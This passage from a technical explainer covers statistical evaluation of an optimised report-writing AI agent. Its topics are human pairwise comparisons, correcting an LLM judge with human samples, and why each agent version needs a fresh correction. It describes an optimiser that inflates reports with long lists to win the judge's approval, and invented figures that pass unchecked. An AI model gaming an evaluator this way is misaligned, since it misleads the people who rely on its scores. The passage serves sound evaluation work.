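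Removing names may not hide which version wrote a report. If the new agent always recommends seven markets, the analysts will soon recognise its work. METR concedes that its maintainers may have recognised an agent's style, or remembered a patch that their project had merged. The builder can ask the analysts to guess which version wrote each report. If they are usually right, their preferences may partly reflect what they expect of the new version.

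Seeing several answers to the same task could also affect reviewers' verdicts. METR spread the patches for each issue over separate rounds and found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient in later rounds.

Suppose the new version wins 60 of the 100 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} = 0.049$$

and the 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. The new version is probably better, but the evidence is borderline. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. If analysts really do prefer the new version 60% of the time, the builder needs about 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it. Five analysts comparing the same 20 pairs would not count as 100 independent comparisons.

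Analysts' mistakes pull the measured win rate towards 50%. If the new version's report is better on 70% of briefs and analysts recognise the better report 80% of the time, the new version wins $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2$, or 62%, of the comparisons. A modest win rate can therefore come from a small improvement or from careless reading. Giving some pairs to two analysts helps to tell these apart.

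### Correcting the judge with a human sample

A company may want to know what share of the new reports is acceptable, as well as whether they are better than the old ones. An automated judge can check far more reports than people can, and people can check a small sample to correct the judge's average.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 1,000 new reports. The builder draws a separate random sample of 100 reports by the same agent, and both the judge and people check them:

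| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

In this sample, the judge's pass rate is 20 points too high. Subtracting 20 points from its 90% on the large set gives a corrected rate of 70%. In general, if $\bar f$ is the judge's pass rate on the large set, and $y_i$ and $f_i$ are the human and judge verdicts on report $i$ of the $n$ in the sample, the corrected rate is

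$$\hat g = \bar f + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The large set helps show whether the 100 sampled reports were typical. If the judge had passed 94% of the large set but still 90% of the sample, the corrected rate would be 74%, because the sample would seem to contain slightly worse reports than usual.

The standard error combines the uncertainty in both parts. The judge's verdicts on the large set have a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1$, or 0.09. The human and judge verdicts differ on 20 of the 100 reports, always in the same direction, so the differences have a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8$, or 0.16:

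$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{1000} + \frac{0.16}{100}} = 0.041$$

The 100 human labels alone also give 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 points. Adding the judge's 1,000 verdicts reduces the error only to 4.1 points. It would take 124 human labels to get the same precision without a judge, so the judge replaces about 24 human labels, and a more accurate judge would replace more.

This method is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes as combining a few clean labels with many imperfect ones. In a test in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the judge's average was wrong by about 13 points. Three versions of the method removed the bias and gave intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone, equivalent to having about 40% to 55% more human labels.

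*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a different correction, based on the judge's error rates. It reverses the formula that Jain and colleagues use for a lenient judge. If $P$ is the judge's pass rate, $v^{+}$ the share of good reports that it passes and $v^{-}$ the share of bad reports that it fails, the true rate is

$$g = \frac{P + v^{-} - 1}{v^{+} + v^{-} - 1}$$

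In the example, the judge passed all 70 good reports and failed 10 of the 30 bad ones, so $v^{+}$ is 1 and $v^{-}$ is one third. The formula again gives 70%, but with a standard error of about 8 points, twice that of the simpler correction. The denominator is only one third, so dividing by it triples any error in the numerator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which analyses the same formula, assumes that the denominator isn't zero and that the two samples are independent.

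### Why each version needs a new correction

Although $v^{+}$ and $v^{-}$ describe the judge, a builder can measure them once and reuse them for every version of the agent only if the judge makes the same mistakes on every version's reports. Optimisation tends to change those mistakes.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the original agent's reports and people pass 70%, so the correction is 10 points. The optimiser then changes the agent to include long lists of markets, which make the judge more likely to pass a report. The judge passes 90% of the new reports, while people still pass 70%. Reusing the old correction gives the new agent 80%, a 10-point gain even though people pass no more reports than before. Having people check a sample of the new reports would show that the correction is now 20 points.

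Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly reuse can go wrong. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead in points were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
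| Error-rate formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The reused correction made the judge's mistake much larger, yet its interval was narrow enough to look convincing. The judge was better at recognising Qwen's wrong answers than Gemma's, and for Gemma the formula's denominator was only about 0.09. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference identified the better model, and it overstated that model's lead.

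Two versions of one agent usually run on the same model, so the judge's mistakes may differ less between them than between Gemma and Qwen. But an optimiser selects for reports that the judge passes, and Fiedler's experiment involved no such selection. Finding no clear difference in the judge's accuracy between two systems isn't enough to justify reusing a correction. Fiedler found no clear difference on mathematics questions, yet the reused correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

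The builder needs human labels only for the original agent and the final one, not for all sixty candidates. If each version gets 100 labels on a separate set of briefs, and both corrected rates are as uncertain as the one in the example, the standard error of the gain is about 5.8 points. Using the same briefs for both versions would usually reduce this error.

### The limits of human ratings

Expert review is slow. If an analyst needs an hour to compare two market reports and check their main figures, 200 comparisons take five working weeks. That is a lot of work for one final measurement, though far less than having people read all 1,680 reports in the planned search. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review needed a specialist and took days.

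Human evaluations are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on the decisions of European executives, prefers human evaluation for such open-ended tasks. But it notes that a different group of evaluators would produce different scores, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. A company that optimises its agent again next year should therefore keep the old reports and have the new analysts rate the old and new reports together.

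A single analyst's verdict on a single report is weak evidence, because even well-qualified experts disagree. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, although on average they considered those patches 90% of the way to acceptable. NeurIPS tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

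People can also be swayed by polish, and like LLM judges they tend to prefer longer answers, though they may sometimes be right to. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that people's scores for a set of summaries rose with length (a correlation of 0.79), and treats length in that case as a genuine sign of quality. Removing the judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the summaries that people rated highest, and its success fell from 0.52 to 0.43. A builder who subtracts a length bonus from the judge's scores could make the judge worse in the same way. But the human scores can't show whether the extra length helped readers or only impressed them.

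Correcting a judge with human labels brings its average closer to people's opinions, which may be wrong. An analyst who never opens the sources will pass an invented growth figure just as the judge does, and the report will still be scored as good after the correction. The analysts should check a few randomly chosen figures in each report against their sources, and record the result separately from which report they prefer.
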